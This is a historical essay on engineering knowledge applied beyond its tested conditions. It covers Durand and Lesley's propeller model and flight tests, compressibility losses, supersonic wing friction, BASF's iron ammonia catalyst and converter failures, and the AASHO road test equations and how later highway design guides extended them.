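The aircraft carried no instrument that could measure thrust, so Lesley calculated it from the way the aircraft moved. In a steady glide without thrust, the pull of gravity along the flight path equals the drag. The pilot made a series of glides at 50 to 135 miles an hour, while a streamlined instrument trailing on a cable recorded the angle of descent. From these Lesley could find the aircraft's drag at any speed in that range. The pilot then flew each propeller at full throttle, climbing at the low speeds and diving at the high ones. In a climb the thrust has to overcome the drag and also haul the aircraft uphill, so for drag $D$, weight $W$ and angle of climb $\gamma$

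$$T = D + W\sin\gamma$$

In one run the aircraft weighed 2,049 pounds and climbed at an angle of 8.5 degrees at 84 miles an hour. The drag was 286 pounds and the component of weight along the flight path was 303 pounds, so the thrust was 589 pounds.

To find the power, Lesley measured the engine's output on a test stand before and after the flights and counted its revolutions in the air. In the same run, the engine delivered 183 horsepower, of which the propeller turned 133 into useful work, an efficiency of just over 72 per cent.

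Both methods had weak points. The angle of the flight path was uncertain by half a degree, which could cause an error of 17 pounds in the thrust, or 4 per cent in some runs. The engine also lost about 3½ per cent of its power between the two calibrations. Lesley assumed that the loss was steady and gave each of the 34 test flights its own power curve. This reduced the scatter in each propeller's results, which gives the assumption some support.

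The flight results also depended partly on the models. To glide without thrust, the pilot had to run the engine at the speed where the propeller neither pulls nor brakes, and that speed came from a model test. When the pilot missed that speed, Lesley used the model's thrust to correct the drag, sometimes by as much as a sixth. Even an 8 per cent error in the model's thrust would change the drag by little more than 1 per cent, so relying on the model probably didn't affect the results much.

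### Why efficiency agreed best

By now Durand and Lesley were using coefficients based on the turning speed, $C_T = T/\rho N^2D^4$ for thrust and $C_P = P/\rho N^3D^5$ for power. The efficiency is then

$$\eta = \frac{C_T}{C_P}\times\frac{V}{ND}$$

so anything that raises thrust and power in the same proportion leaves it unchanged. At $V/ND = 0.60$, the propeller with a pitch ratio of 0.6 gave these results:

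| | Model | Flight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_T$ | 0.0454 | 0.0485 | +7% |
| $C_P$ | 0.0374 | 0.0395 | +6% |
| Efficiency | 0.73 | 0.74 | +1% |

Durand and Lesley thought the size and speed of the blades might explain the extra thrust and power. Blade width times air speed was about eight times greater in flight than in the tunnel, and a formula for wing sections suggested that this would raise the lift enough to account for the whole average excess of 8 per cent. They also noted that the propeller shaft in flight tilted by up to 10 degrees from the direction of travel, while the model's shaft did not tilt. An error in the engine's power would have changed $C_P$ but not $C_T$, and so would have changed the efficiency. The agreement in efficiency is therefore mild evidence that the power figures were sound, unless errors in thrust and power happened to match.

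For four of the five shapes, the charts were accurate to within about 3 per cent on how efficiently a propeller would use its engine's power. They were less accurate on absorbed power, which a designer needs to know to match the propeller to the engine, the hardest of the designer's tasks according to Watts. Because absorbed power varies roughly as the cube of the turning speed, the error meant that an engine intended to run at 1,800 revolutions a minute would settle nearer 1,750. That is tolerable, and a designer could remove most of the error by adding 8 per cent to the charted power, without knowing whether Durand and Lesley had explained it correctly.

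The flight tests were less repeatable than this suggests. *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight* (Crowley and Mixson, 1927) used the same method on the same aircraft, and one of its propellers was an exact duplicate of one flown in 1924. The 1924 original had reached an efficiency of 76.5 per cent in flight, against about 73 for its model, but none of the five propellers in the new tests exceeded 71.

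Crowley and Mixson blamed the shortfall mainly on tip speed, since the full-sized blade tips moved two or three times as fast as the model's. This may explain the gap between flight and model, but it can hardly explain the gap between the two sets of flights, in which the propeller must have turned at much the same speeds. A more likely cause of that gap is the aircraft's measured drag, which changed between the two sets of tests by more than new fabric on the aircraft seemed to justify, though careful rechecking found no mistake. The flights therefore confirmed the charts only to within several per cent.

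Crowley and Mixson also tried to compare two propellers that differed only in blade cross-section. The new section had a better ratio of lift to drag, but the propeller that used it had a lower peak efficiency and absorbed less power. They suspected that this propeller, perhaps made of different wood, had twisted more under load and so run at a lower pitch. They had measured the blade angles before and after the flights but could not measure them in the air. Durand had left stiffness out of his charts, and here its effect was probably large enough to hide the effect of the blade section. Material also mattered in other ways. Weick, in *Full-Scale Wind-Tunnel Tests of a Series of Metal Propellers*, found metal propellers 4 to 7 per cent more efficient than standard wooden ones on a VE-7, a gain that charts made from wooden models could not have shown.

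### Calculating the curves instead

Durand and Lesley also tried to calculate their tunnel results by the blade-element method. For *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, they had 48 small wings made to match the blade sections of 80 model propellers at five points along the blade. The California Institute of Technology measured the lift and drag of each wing at a range of angles.

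The calculation is simple. If a propeller has a pitch of 2.7 feet and advances 1.5 feet in each turn, the blade 13 inches from the centre is set at just under 22 degrees to the plane of rotation, and its path through the air is at a little over 12 degrees to that plane. The air therefore meets the blade there at about 9 degrees. The wing tests give the lift and drag for that angle, and adding up the forces along the blade gives the thrust and torque.

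Durand and Lesley left out the uncertain corrections, such as the one for the speed the propeller adds to the incoming air. They hoped the resulting errors would be regular enough to remove with a simple rule.

Of 300 power values calculated from theory in the normal working range, 153 were too low and 147 too high, with an average error of 7.6 per cent. The calculated efficiencies were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points. For model 1 at $V/ND = 0.5$, the calculated power was 13 per cent too low, and the calculated efficiency was 0.650, compared with a measured 0.667. The calculated power was usually too low for narrow blades and too high for wide ones, but the errors varied too much within each group for a single correction to fix them.

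It is not clear how much of this error came from the theory. When the Californian laboratory made a second copy of one wing, about a hundredth of an inch thinner in one place, it measured 8 per cent more lift. Testing another wing a second time gave a similar difference. Langley then tested five of the wings, also at 30 miles an hour, and the powers calculated from the two laboratories' data differed by about 7.5 per cent, nearly the same as the average error of the whole method. At such low speeds the air flowed over the thicker sections in more than one pattern, and the lift could jump suddenly. In effect Durand and Lesley were predicting propeller data from wing data, and the wing data were the less reliable of the two, so a better theory would not have helped much until someone could measure the wings more accurately.

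Max Munk, a NACA aerodynamicist, had more success by starting from the propeller measurements. Munk (1924), in *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, looked in them for the mechanism by which a propeller works. In the momentum theory, the thrust determines the speed $w$ that a propeller adds to the air:

$$\frac{w}{V} = \sqrt{1+\frac{8T_c}{\pi}}-1$$

For the 8-foot propeller in Durand's worked example, this is a quarter of the flight speed. Munk plotted the nominal speed of the slipstream against the speed of the blade tips, measuring both as multiples of the flight speed. Under flight conditions, the points for each propeller fell on a straight line. The slope of the line depended chiefly on the effective width of the blades, and its position depended chiefly on their effective pitch. Crowley and Mixson flew a full-sized duplicate of one Stanford model, and the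 later Stanford figures for that model fit this pattern well, staying within about 4 per cent of a straight line between $V/ND = 0.80$ and $0.54$.

This is roughly how a set of wings should behave. Lift rises in proportion to the angle at which the air meets a wing, a wider wing gives more lift, and the pitch sets the point at which lift starts. Munk could replace each measured curve with two numbers, and a designer could estimate both for a new propeller of similar type. The comparison with wings also makes interpolation between the tested models safer, because it gives a physical reason to expect the curves to shift smoothly. It helps much less with an unusual propeller or with conditions outside ordinary flight.

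### The fuselage and the speed of sound

The original model propellers were tested with no aircraft behind them. For the 1924 comparison, Durand hung a model of the VE-7's wings and forward fuselage on piano wires just behind the propeller, so that he could measure the forces on the propeller and the model separately. The propeller's wake increases the aircraft's drag by an amount $A$, so if the propeller's thrust is $T$, the useful thrust is $T-A$.

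Durand and Lesley found that the aircraft reduced the propeller's efficiency by 3 to 5 per cent over the working range, and by more for propellers with high pitch and narrow blades. In Durand's example, this would be a loss of two or three of the 67 useful horsepower. At high values of $V/ND$ the aircraft instead increased efficiency, because the fuselage slows the air ahead of it and a propeller pulls harder in slower air. Designers could rarely benefit from this, because limits on diameter kept most propellers out of that range. Durand and Lesley declined to draw a general rule from only five propellers.

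Tip speed mattered more. Durand had left the speed of sound out of his charts, which was reasonable for the propellers he had in mind. In his worked example the tips move at about 500 feet a second, less than half the speed of sound. Tips on later aircraft moved much faster. The first full-scale NACA tests showed little or no loss of efficiency at tip speeds below about 1,000 feet a second, but they used blades set at only 6 to 10 degrees.

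*The Effect of Compressibility on Eight Full-Scale Propellers* (Biermann and Hartman, 1938) extended the range of blade angles to 30 degrees, to cover the settings that aircraft by then used for take-off and climb. The tests used propellers 9½ to 11 feet across, mounted on a real engine in a NACA wind tunnel. Efficiency began to fall when the tips reached between 0.5 and 0.7 of the speed of sound, or roughly 560 to 780 feet a second. At 0.8, some propellers had lost more than 20 per cent of their thrust power, where the earlier tests would have led a designer to expect no loss. The effect of tip speed therefore depends on the blade angle, which is another interaction between parameters.

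Biermann and Hartman had good reason to suspect trouble at steeper blade settings. Tests on wing sections had shown that air speeds up as it passes over a blade, so it can exceed the speed of sound even when the blade itself is moving slower than sound. A shock wave then forms, which turns some of the air's kinetic energy into heat, raises the drag and reduces the lift. This happens at lower speeds when the section is thick or meets the air at a steep angle, as a steeply set blade does during take-off. Engineers could therefore predict where the existing propeller data were likely to fail, but they still needed propeller tests to measure the loss of efficiency.

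The shape of the section also mattered. In stationary tests, Enos (1937), in *Some Full Scale Static Propeller Characteristics*, noticed the effect at tip speeds above 700 feet a second with one common type of section, but only above 900 with two others. Thinner blades lost less efficiency at high speed, but in Biermann and Hartman's tests they were no better overall because the thicker propeller was more efficient to begin with. Later designs improved on this. Maynard and Steinberg, in *The Effect of Blade-Section Thickness Ratios on the Aerodynamic Characteristics*, reported efficiencies of about 93 per cent with the tips at 0.9 of the speed of sound and 84 per cent at 1.1, which they attributed to thin, efficient sections. These are the best figures from tests at airspeeds up to 500 miles an hour, so they are not directly comparable with losses at take-off.

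### Two wings in the wrong order

A decade after Biermann and Hartman's tests, Vincenti had a theory that did give definite numbers, but it ranked two wings in the wrong order. He ran a supersonic wind tunnel at NACA's Ames laboratory in California, where his team tested 19 related wings between 1946 and 1948. Two of them were triangular, with a ridge across the thickest part, 20 per cent of the way back from the front edge on one wing and halfway back on the other.

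Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had just calculated the drag of such wings at supersonic speeds. According to his theory, moving the ridge forward should greatly reduce the drag once the ridge was swept back more sharply than the cone of disturbance that spreads from a point in a supersonic stream. Only the wing with the forward ridge met this condition. But when Vincenti's team tested both wings at 1.53 times the speed of sound, the wing with the forward ridge had the higher drag.

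Puckett's theory treated air as frictionless, so the team expected both measurements to be higher than his figures. Friction could reverse the order of the two wings only if it was much greater on one than on the other. Friction is low where the air next to the surface flows in smooth layers and much higher where the flow is turbulent, but nobody could predict where the flow would change from smooth to turbulent. The team therefore calculated the total drag for entirely smooth flow and for entirely turbulent flow. The measured drag of the wing with the forward ridge was slightly above the turbulent figure, and that of the other wing was about midway between the two figures. This was indirect evidence that friction had reversed the order.

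Vincenti then came across a British report in the laboratory's library. W. E. Gray, at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, had found that a liquid film on a wing dries more slowly where the flow is smooth. Gray had used this effect at low speeds, and the Ames team took about a month to make the method work in a supersonic tunnel. They painted the wings black, coated them with a mixture that was mostly glycerine, and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. They then dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck only where the surface was still wet. The flow was smooth over about a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge, compared with three-quarters of the other wing.

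The drag measurements had shown that Puckett's theory was incomplete, but his calculated pressures helped the team explain the difference. Air tends to flow smoothly where the pressure falls from front to back, and to become turbulent where it rises. On the wing with the forward ridge, the calculated pressures rose over much of the surface, in about the places where the powder had blown away. The forward ridge therefore reduced the drag from pressure but increased the drag from friction by enough to cancel the benefit.

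The explanation also affects how far a designer can rely on the test. The models were only 6 inches across, and the point at which smooth flow breaks down depends on a wing's size and speed as well as its shape. From the two drag figures alone, a designer would put the ridge halfway back, but one who knew about the friction would first want to find out how much of a full-sized wing would keep its smooth flow.

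## The ammonia catalyst, found before its mechanism was known

The team at Ames used a coat of glycerine and talcum powder to explain its odd drag figures. Chemists took much longer to learn how iron helps nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia. The German chemical company BASF began making ammonia over an iron catalyst in 1913, at first for fertiliser. Sixty years later, specialists still could not say whether the nitrogen reacted as whole molecules or as separate atoms. In the meantime, the industry relied on a record of which mixtures worked and what spoiled them.

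### What thermodynamics could predict

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without becoming part of the product. It has no effect on the equilibrium, the point at which ammonia breaks down as fast as it forms. Fritz Haber, a professor at Karlsruhe, could therefore calculate the highest possible yield before he had a good catalyst. The reaction is

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

Four volumes of gas become two, so higher pressure favours ammonia. Suppose the gases start in the right proportions and behave ideally, and let $x$ be the fraction of ammonia at equilibrium. At pressure $P$,

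$$\frac{x}{(1-x)^2} = cP$$

where $c$ depends only on temperature. At 600°C and one atmosphere, Haber's figure for $x$ was 0.00049, or about one part in 2,000. At 200 atmospheres the right-hand side is 200 times larger, and $x$ comes to a little over 8 per cent. At 500°C the same calculation gives 17.6 per cent. According to Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*, Haber set his assistant Robert Le Rossignol to achieve the 8 per cent in a steel apparatus.

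The reaction gives out heat, so a cooler mixture yields more ammonia at equilibrium but takes longer to reach it. Haber needed a catalyst that worked quickly at a moderate temperature. He could not use thermodynamics to find one, because a catalyst's speed depends on how fast gases react on its surface, and nobody could calculate that for any metal.

Haber and Le Rossignol tried manganese, iron, chromium and nickel before they found that osmium and uranium worked much better. In July 1909 they demonstrated the process to visitors from BASF. By one account a seal failed, and Carl Bosch, the company's nitrogen specialist, left before the repair. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw liquid ammonia the next day.

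Neither osmium nor uranium suited a factory. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalled that finely divided osmium evaporates as an oxide when air reaches it, and that oxygen and water easily spoil uranium. Osmium was also extremely scarce. Even the largest estimate of the world's stock, 80 kilograms in Ertl's (2007) *Reactions at Surfaces*, would not have supported an industry. Bosch put the stock at a few kilograms, and Travis thinks the 100 grams or so that BASF bought was probably most of it.

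### Twenty-four small reactors

Iron was cheap, but earlier trials by Haber and others had suggested that no known form of it could support a practical process, according to *Catalytic agent for use in producing ammonia*, the American patent that Bosch, Mittasch and colleagues filed in 1910. The encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin* reports that Mittasch had a hunch that the metal briefly combined with nitrogen to form a nitride, and that he remembered that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. This gave him a reason to try mixtures, but he did not know which ones or in what proportions.

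His colleague Georg Stern designed a small air-cooled reactor for testing about two grams of catalyst under pressure. Each test took a long time because the chemists needed to know whether a catalyst would last, so BASF built 24 identical reactors and ran them day and night for years. Travis, drawing on Mittasch's own accounts, says the group ran more than 2,000 screening experiments before it settled on iron with an additive. Bosch's total of 20,000 includes all the tests over the years, even those that improved the catalyst after its discovery. The number of different compositions was presumably smaller, since some tests must have repeated a recipe under other conditions.

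The successful material came from a Swedish iron ore. Bosch and Mittasch's patent reports that magnetite, a natural iron oxide, gave much more ammonia than pure iron oxide, provided it was free of arsenic and sulphur. Something in the ore besides iron was helping, and the chemists could look for it by adding one substance at a time to pure iron. BASF's first patent on mixed catalysts dates from January 1910, six months after Haber's demonstration.

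### What helped, what poisoned, and what worked in pairs

Chemists call an additive that improves a catalyst a promoter. The American patent lists nearly thirty elements whose compounds promote iron, including aluminium, magnesium and potassium. As little as 0.2 per cent of alumina (aluminium oxide) could raise the yield considerably. A catalyst of 98 per cent iron and 2 per cent alumina produced a gas containing more than 8 per cent ammonia at 200 atmospheres and around 500°C, and continued to do so for at least several weeks. That is a little under half of what thermodynamics allows at 500°C, so the chemists also knew how much more they could improve the yield.

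The catalyst's poisons include sulphur, arsenic, phosphorus, lead and carbon monoxide. Iron sold as pure could contain enough traces of poison to ruin it as a catalyst. This may be one reason earlier experimenters had reported poor and inconsistent results with iron. They had treated iron as a single substance and so overlooked a parameter, its impurities, that mattered more than almost anything they varied.

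Additives also affect one another. A little sulphur made iron nearly useless as a catalyst, but the right treatment with magnesia could overcome the sulphur's effect. *Ammonia synthesis process and catalyst* (Larson, 1928) gave figures for pairs of promoters, and *Aluminum Oxide Activation of Iron Catalysts for Synthesis of Ammonia* (Mittasch and Keunecke, 1932) compared several ways of combining iron with alumina.

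| Catalyst | Conditions | Ammonia in the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Pure iron (Larson) | 100 atmospheres, 450°C | 3.24% |
| Iron with one alkali or alkaline-earth oxide (Larson) | 900 atmospheres, 500°C | under 6% |
| Iron with 1% sodium oxide and 2% magnesium oxide (Larson) | "normal synthesis conditions" | 20–25% |
| Iron with about 10% alumina, several preparations (Mittasch and Keunecke) | 200 atmospheres, 500°C | 8.5–11.6% |

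The rows come from different conditions, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much each change contributed. But the yield in the second row is poor even with the benefit of very high pressure, which makes Larson's case for the pair fairly convincing. Heat also damaged the single-additive catalysts, which gave less than 1 per cent ammonia when Larson returned them to 500°C after a spell at 750°C.

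Larson and Brooks (1926), in *Ammonia Catalysts*, added 16 oxides to iron one at a time and found that only five helped, far fewer than BASF's list would suggest. Their conditions may have differed from BASF's, and BASF, as the patent holder, also had a reason to claim as much as possible. Combining two chemically similar oxides gave about the same result as using either alone, but two oxides that differed in acidity helped more together than either did separately. Potash with alumina was among the very active pairs. A chemist could use this rule to choose the next mixture to test without knowing why it held.

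Bosch, Mittasch and their co-inventors suggested that their treatment might remove poisons, activate promoters or change the iron physically, but declined to bind themselves to "any theoretical explanation". Larson offered no theory either. BASF did have one good idea as early as April 1910, when it suggested in a German patent, which Bosch quoted in his lecture, that the added oxides formed a fine skeleton inside the iron and stopped its surface from deteriorating.

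### Running a plant on the record

For its laboratory tests, BASF used pure hydrogen, a by-product of making chlorine. A large plant needed hydrogen from coal, which still contained about 2 per cent carbon monoxide after treatment. The engineers knew that carbon monoxide poisoned the catalyst, so they washed it out with a copper solution and monitored the remainder. They also built an instrument that detected oxygen down to 0.01 per cent and set off an alarm if the level became dangerous.

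Larson's patent distinguishes temporary catalyst poisons from permanent ones, which would help an operator after a fault. If carbon monoxide, oxygen or water gets into the gas, the catalyst recovers nearly all its activity once the gas is clean again, but sulphur damages it permanently.

However, the record had gaps. For more than ten years, BASF heated its converters by burning a little hydrogen inside them, which produced steam. Bosch recalled that the water "did not appear to harm" the catalyst, but by 1932 he knew that steam reduced the yield. BASF had been losing some ammonia without realising why, though this put nobody in danger.

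Production at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, began on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons of ammonia a day. Once the converters were large enough, the heat of the reaction kept them hot, and operators needed a heater only to start them. One of the first reactors made more than 800,000 tonnes of ammonia over 55 years, according to BASF's *Science around us* (2013).

Few devices are better suited to this kind of knowledge than the ammonia catalyst. Two grams in a test reactor are the same material as a full charge in a plant, so if the gas and temperature match, chemists do not need a similarity law like the one Durand used for propellers. The material is stable, and anyone who follows the recipe carefully can repeat the test. Operators mainly care how much ammonia comes out and how long the catalyst lasts, and the tests measured both. If the catalyst begins to fail, the yield drops, and operators can replace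 it.

### Steel, hydrogen and heat

The pressure vessel was much more dangerous. Bosch's first trial converters were steel tubes with walls about 30 millimetres thick, heated from outside. He had put them in a reinforced concrete chamber away from the main works, and both burst after 80 hours. The small reactors had not failed this way because air kept their outer walls cool, so the steel that held the pressure never became hot enough to fail.

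Bosch had trained as a metallurgist and examined the burst tubes under a microscope. He had first suspected nitrogen, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged steel. Hydrogen had entered the hot metal and removed the carbon that gave it strength. He thought that the hydrogen then formed a brittle alloy with the iron. Later work showed that most of the cracking came from methane, which formed inside the steel and could not escape.

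Bosch solved the problem with a thin lining of soft steel that contained the gas and a strong outer jacket that supported the lining against the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but it escaped through grooves and small holes in the jacket before it could do any damage. The design worked even though Bosch's explanation was partly wrong, because it only required that the hydrogen escape harmlessly.

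External heating also made the jackets buckle and crack, and there were several heavy explosions inside the protective chambers before BASF moved the heat source inside the converter. Engineers could tackle these problems with what they knew about the strength of hot steel. Thermodynamics also limited how much heat the reaction could produce, because the equilibrium shifts back towards nitrogen and hydrogen as the gas gets hotter. The reaction therefore slows down as it approaches that limit.

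The catalyst's long safe use is not evidence that the whole works was safe. More catalyst tests would not have revealed the weakness of the steel or prevented the 1921 explosion at Oppau, which killed more than 500 people, according to BASF's company chronicle. The company traces the explosion to problems with storing a mixed ammonium fertiliser made at the works.

### What the mechanism added

Chemists gradually worked out that the slow step was nitrogen attaching to the iron. This step is hard to study on a working catalyst, because its tiny particles have many kinds of surface. From the 1960s, high-vacuum equipment let researchers study clean, flat crystals. Gerhard Ertl, who received the 2007 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, exposed iron crystals to nitrogen at about 420°C and measured how many nitrogen atoms stuck. Only about one in a million of the molecules that hit the surface split and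 stayed there. An open arrangement of iron atoms split nitrogen much more readily than a tightly packed one. The crystals ranked in the same order by how much ammonia they made at 20 times atmospheric pressure, so the vacuum results applied to the working reaction.

Once the nitrogen has split, the rest is easier. Hydrogen molecules also split on the iron, and each nitrogen atom picks up three hydrogen atoms, one after another, before the ammonia leaves the surface. Potassium speeds up the slow step, the splitting of nitrogen, by holding nitrogen molecules more firmly to the iron. Alumina forms a framework that keeps the iron particles from fusing together, much as BASF had supposed in its 1910 patent. These different roles probably explain why Larson and Brooks got such good results from potash and alumina together. Mittasch's idea of a nitride was also fairly close to correct, since the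 nitrogen atoms do bond to the iron for a time.

Ertl could then combine the rates of the individual steps to calculate how much ammonia a converter should produce. His results almost exactly matched the yields of industrial plants. This is the kind of underlying theory that Mittasch lacked. An engineer can use it to estimate the yield under untried conditions, as long as the same steps still control the reaction. A chemist looking for a better catalyst knows from it to concentrate on splitting nitrogen.

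The practical gain was smaller than one might expect, because the plants were already working well. In 2007, almost all of them still used an iron catalyst of Mittasch's type. Testing is also still necessary. When the manufacturers Clariant and Casale introduced a more active iron catalyst, D'Alessandri, Filippi and colleagues (2022) considered performance evaluation essential before it went on the market.

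## Road design formulas used beyond the traffic they were tested on

BASF's chemists could learn how a full charge of catalyst would behave in a plant by testing two grams for a few weeks. Highway engineers have no comparable test, because a road has to last for decades and they must choose its thickness before it opens. Between 1958 and 1960 the American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO, later AASHTO) sponsored a test in which soldiers drove loaded trucks over specially built roads near Ottawa, Illinois, until many of the roads broke up. American engineers used the resulting formulas for the rest of the century, often for roads that would carry tens of times as much traffic as the test roads had.

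### The loops and the trucks

According to the Highway Research Board's *The AASHO Road Test* (1962), the site had six loops, each with two long straights and a turnaround at either end. One straight was surfaced with asphalt and the other with concrete. Contractors divided the straights into 836 test sections, each one lane wide. The asphalt lay on a base of crushed limestone and a subbase of sand and gravel.

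| Loop | Axle loads in the two lanes (pounds) | Asphalt surface (inches) | Base (inches) | Subbase (inches) | Concrete slab (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no traffic | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 8, 16 | 2.5 to 12.5 |
| 2 | 2,000 single; 6,000 single | 0 to 3 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 4 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3 | 12,000 single; 24,000 tandem | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 4, 8 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 4 | 18,000 single; 32,000 tandem | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 6 | 4, 8, 12 | 5 to 9.5 |
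| 5 | 22,400 single; 40,000 tandem | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 6, 9 | 4, 8, 12 | 6.5 to 11 |
| 6 | 30,000 single; 48,000 tandem | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 6, 9 | 8, 12, 16 | 8 to 12.5 |

A tandem is a pair of axles close together that share the load. Loops 3 to 6 each contained all 27 combinations of three asphalt, three base and three subbase thicknesses. Many designs appeared in more than one loop, so the staff could compare the same design under different loads.

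Every truck in a given lane had the same axle load. The soldiers drove for more than 18 hours on most days and covered 17 million miles in 25 months. By then, each surviving section had taken 1,114,000 axle loads. The Board needed sections to fail, so it had built many of them too thin for their traffic.

It also needed a definition of failure. A panel of engineers, truckers, car makers and others rated 138 stretches of ordinary road in three states on a scale from 0 to 5, and the staff fitted a formula that turned physical measurements into approximately the same ratings. For asphalt the formula is

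$$p = 5.03 - 1.91\log_{10}(1+SV) - 1.38\,RD^2 - 0.01\sqrt{C+P}$$

where $p$ is the *serviceability* of the road, $SV$ measures roughness along the wheel tracks, $RD$ is the depth of the ruts in inches, and $C+P$ is the extent of cracking and patching. Roughness matters most, and a rut half an inch deep lowers the rating by only 0.35. The staff calculated $p$ for every section every two weeks.

### The performance equation

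The staff then fitted an equation for how serviceability falls with traffic:

$$p = c_0 - (c_0 - c_1)\left(\frac{W}{\rho}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $W$ is the number of axle loads so far. The starting serviceability $c_0$ averaged 4.2 for asphalt and 4.5 for concrete, and $c_1$ is 1.5, the level at which the staff took a section out of the test. Serviceability drops to 1.5 when $W$ reaches $\rho$, so $\rho$ is the life of the section in axle loads. The exponent $\beta$ sets the shape of the decline. If it is below 1, most of the damage comes early, and if it is above 1, the road deteriorates slowly at first and then quickly.

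Both $\rho$ and $\beta$ depend on the pavement and the load. For single axles of $L$ thousand pounds on asphalt, the fitted values were

$$\rho = \frac{10^{5.93}(D+1)^{9.36}}{(L+1)^{4.79}}, \qquad \beta = 0.40 + \frac{0.081(L+1)^{3.23}}{(D+1)^{5.19}}$$

The formula represents the pavement only by $D$, a thickness index that later guides call the structural number. The Federal Highway Administration's *Geotechnical Aspects of Pavements Reference Manual* calculates it by adding 0.44 for each inch of asphalt, 0.14 for each inch of base and 0.11 for each inch of subbase. An inch of asphalt therefore counts as much as about 3 inches of base or 4 of subbase.

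A pavement from loop 4 with 5 inches of asphalt, 6 of base and 8 of subbase has $D = 3.92$. For 18,000-pound axles, $\rho$ is about 1.9 million and $\beta$ about 0.68, so serviceability falls to 2.5, a common limit, after about 960,000 axles. One more inch of asphalt raises the number of axles to about 1.9 million.

Because of the power of 9.36, a small error in thickness causes a large error in predicted life. The Board found that the scatter among the asphalt sections was equivalent to about 14 per cent of the thickness index. In the example, lowering $D$ by 14 per cent gives a life of about 380,000 axles, and raising it by as much gives over 2.2 million. The scatter would presumably be larger on ordinary roads, because the contractors had kept materials and construction more uniform on the test sections.

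The Board tried several mathematical forms for the equation and chose this one mainly because it fitted the data best, though it also considered how well each form agreed with experience of heavier traffic. The choice of form affects predictions much more outside the range of the data than within it, as it does when AI developers project results from small neural networks to large ones. For asphalt overlays on worn pavement, the staff could not find a usable equation because the answer depended too heavily on the form they assumed.

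### How the fourth-power rule follows

Highway engineers often say that the damage an axle does rises with the fourth power of its load. To see where this comes from, compare an 18,000-pound axle with a 30,000-pound one on the same asphalt. Everything in $\rho$ cancels except the load:

$$\frac{\rho_{18}}{\rho_{30}} = \left(\frac{30+1}{18+1}\right)^{4.79} \approx 10.4, \qquad \left(\frac{30}{18}\right)^4 \approx 7.7$$

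Roads & Bridges' *Duplicating The Test* also gives a factor of 10 for these two axles, while the simple fourth-power rule gives a figure about a quarter lower. The factor of 10 assumes that the road is used until its serviceability falls to 1.5. If the engineer sets the limit at 2.5 instead, $\beta$ also affects the result, and the ratio drops to about 6.8 for a pavement with $D = 4$. Damage rises with load to the power of about 4.6 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, so a fourth power is a convenient compromise.

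The rule is still useful. An axle carrying 2,000 pounds, roughly the load on a car's axle, does about 1/6,500 of the damage of an 18,000-pound axle, so designers can practically ignore cars. They convert all other traffic into an equivalent number of 18,000-pound single axles, called standard axles. The conversion depends on the pavement, though. On asphalt, a tandem load of 33,000 pounds did as much damage as one standard axle, but on concrete it took only 29,000 pounds.

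### What the test held fixed

All the sections were built on the same poorly draining silty clay and went through the same two Illinois winters. The main sections used one asphalt mix, one concrete mix and two loose base materials, and had no drains beneath them. The trucks had late-1950s suspensions and tyres, with tyre pressures of about 80 pounds per square inch, compared with about 115 on more recent trucks.

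Climate had a large effect. Of the asphalt sections that failed, 80 per cent failed in spring, although only a quarter of the test traffic ran then. To allow for this, the staff gave spring axle loads a larger weighting when they fitted the asphalt equation. That correction suits places where the ground freezes and thaws, but much of the United States has no spring thaw.

Ageing is harder to correct for. Axle loads accumulated at the same rate in every lane, so a section that had carried more traffic was always older too. The Board thought weathering must have caused some of the damage but could not separate that damage from the damage caused by trucks. Loop 1 had no traffic and its concrete did not crack during the two years of the test, but roads last much longer than that.

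The Board wrote that the relationships were "not intended to be design equations", although they could serve as a basis for design procedures that accounted for soil and other missing variables. It wanted evidence about those variables before anyone applied the results elsewhere.

### From test results to a national design rule

According to the International Society for Concrete Pavements' *History* (2020), AASHO sent interim design procedures to the states in 1962 for a one-year trial, and the procedures soon came into wide use. By the mid-1990s about 80 per cent of states were using the 1972, 1986 or 1993 version of the guide, all of which were still based on the Ottawa data.

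Each version added corrections for conditions that had not varied in the test. The 1972 guide rated soils on a scale from 1 to 10, with the Ottawa clay at 3 and crushed rock at 10. AASHTO filled in the rest of the scale from experience and a few theoretical checks. Each point on the scale multiplies the predicted traffic by $10^{0.372}$, or about 2.4, so moving the same pavement from the clay to crushed rock would multiply its predicted life by about 400, a correction based mostly on judgement.

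The Federal Highway Administration also reports that engineers designed the first interstate highways for 5 to 10 million standard axles, and that the same roads now need designs for 50 to 200 million, sometimes more. The test sections had carried 1.1 million axle loads. For the most heavily loaded sections, which carried 30,000-pound axles in loop 6, that amounts to about 8.6 million standard axles by the fourth-power rule. Designs for 50 to 200 million are still 6 to 23 times that, and the conversion itself relies on the fitted equation.

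Propeller engineers also used their charts outside the tested range, but they could run new wind tunnel tests when tip speeds rose. Running a road test to 100 million axles would take decades, or far more trucks. The Federal Highway Administration concluded that the busiest roads were probably too thin or too thick "to an unknown degree".

### Checking the equations on real roads

In 1987 Congress funded a programme to monitor roads in service across North America. Daleiden, Rauhut and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation of the AASHTO Design Equations and Recommended Improvements*, used its early data to test the guides. For each road, they measured the wear, calculated how much traffic should have caused it, and compared that figure with the states' estimate of actual traffic.

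The equation predicted more than 100 times the estimated traffic on 112 of the 244 asphalt sections, and it predicted less than the estimate on only nine. An engineer who trusted it would have expected these roads to last much longer than they did.

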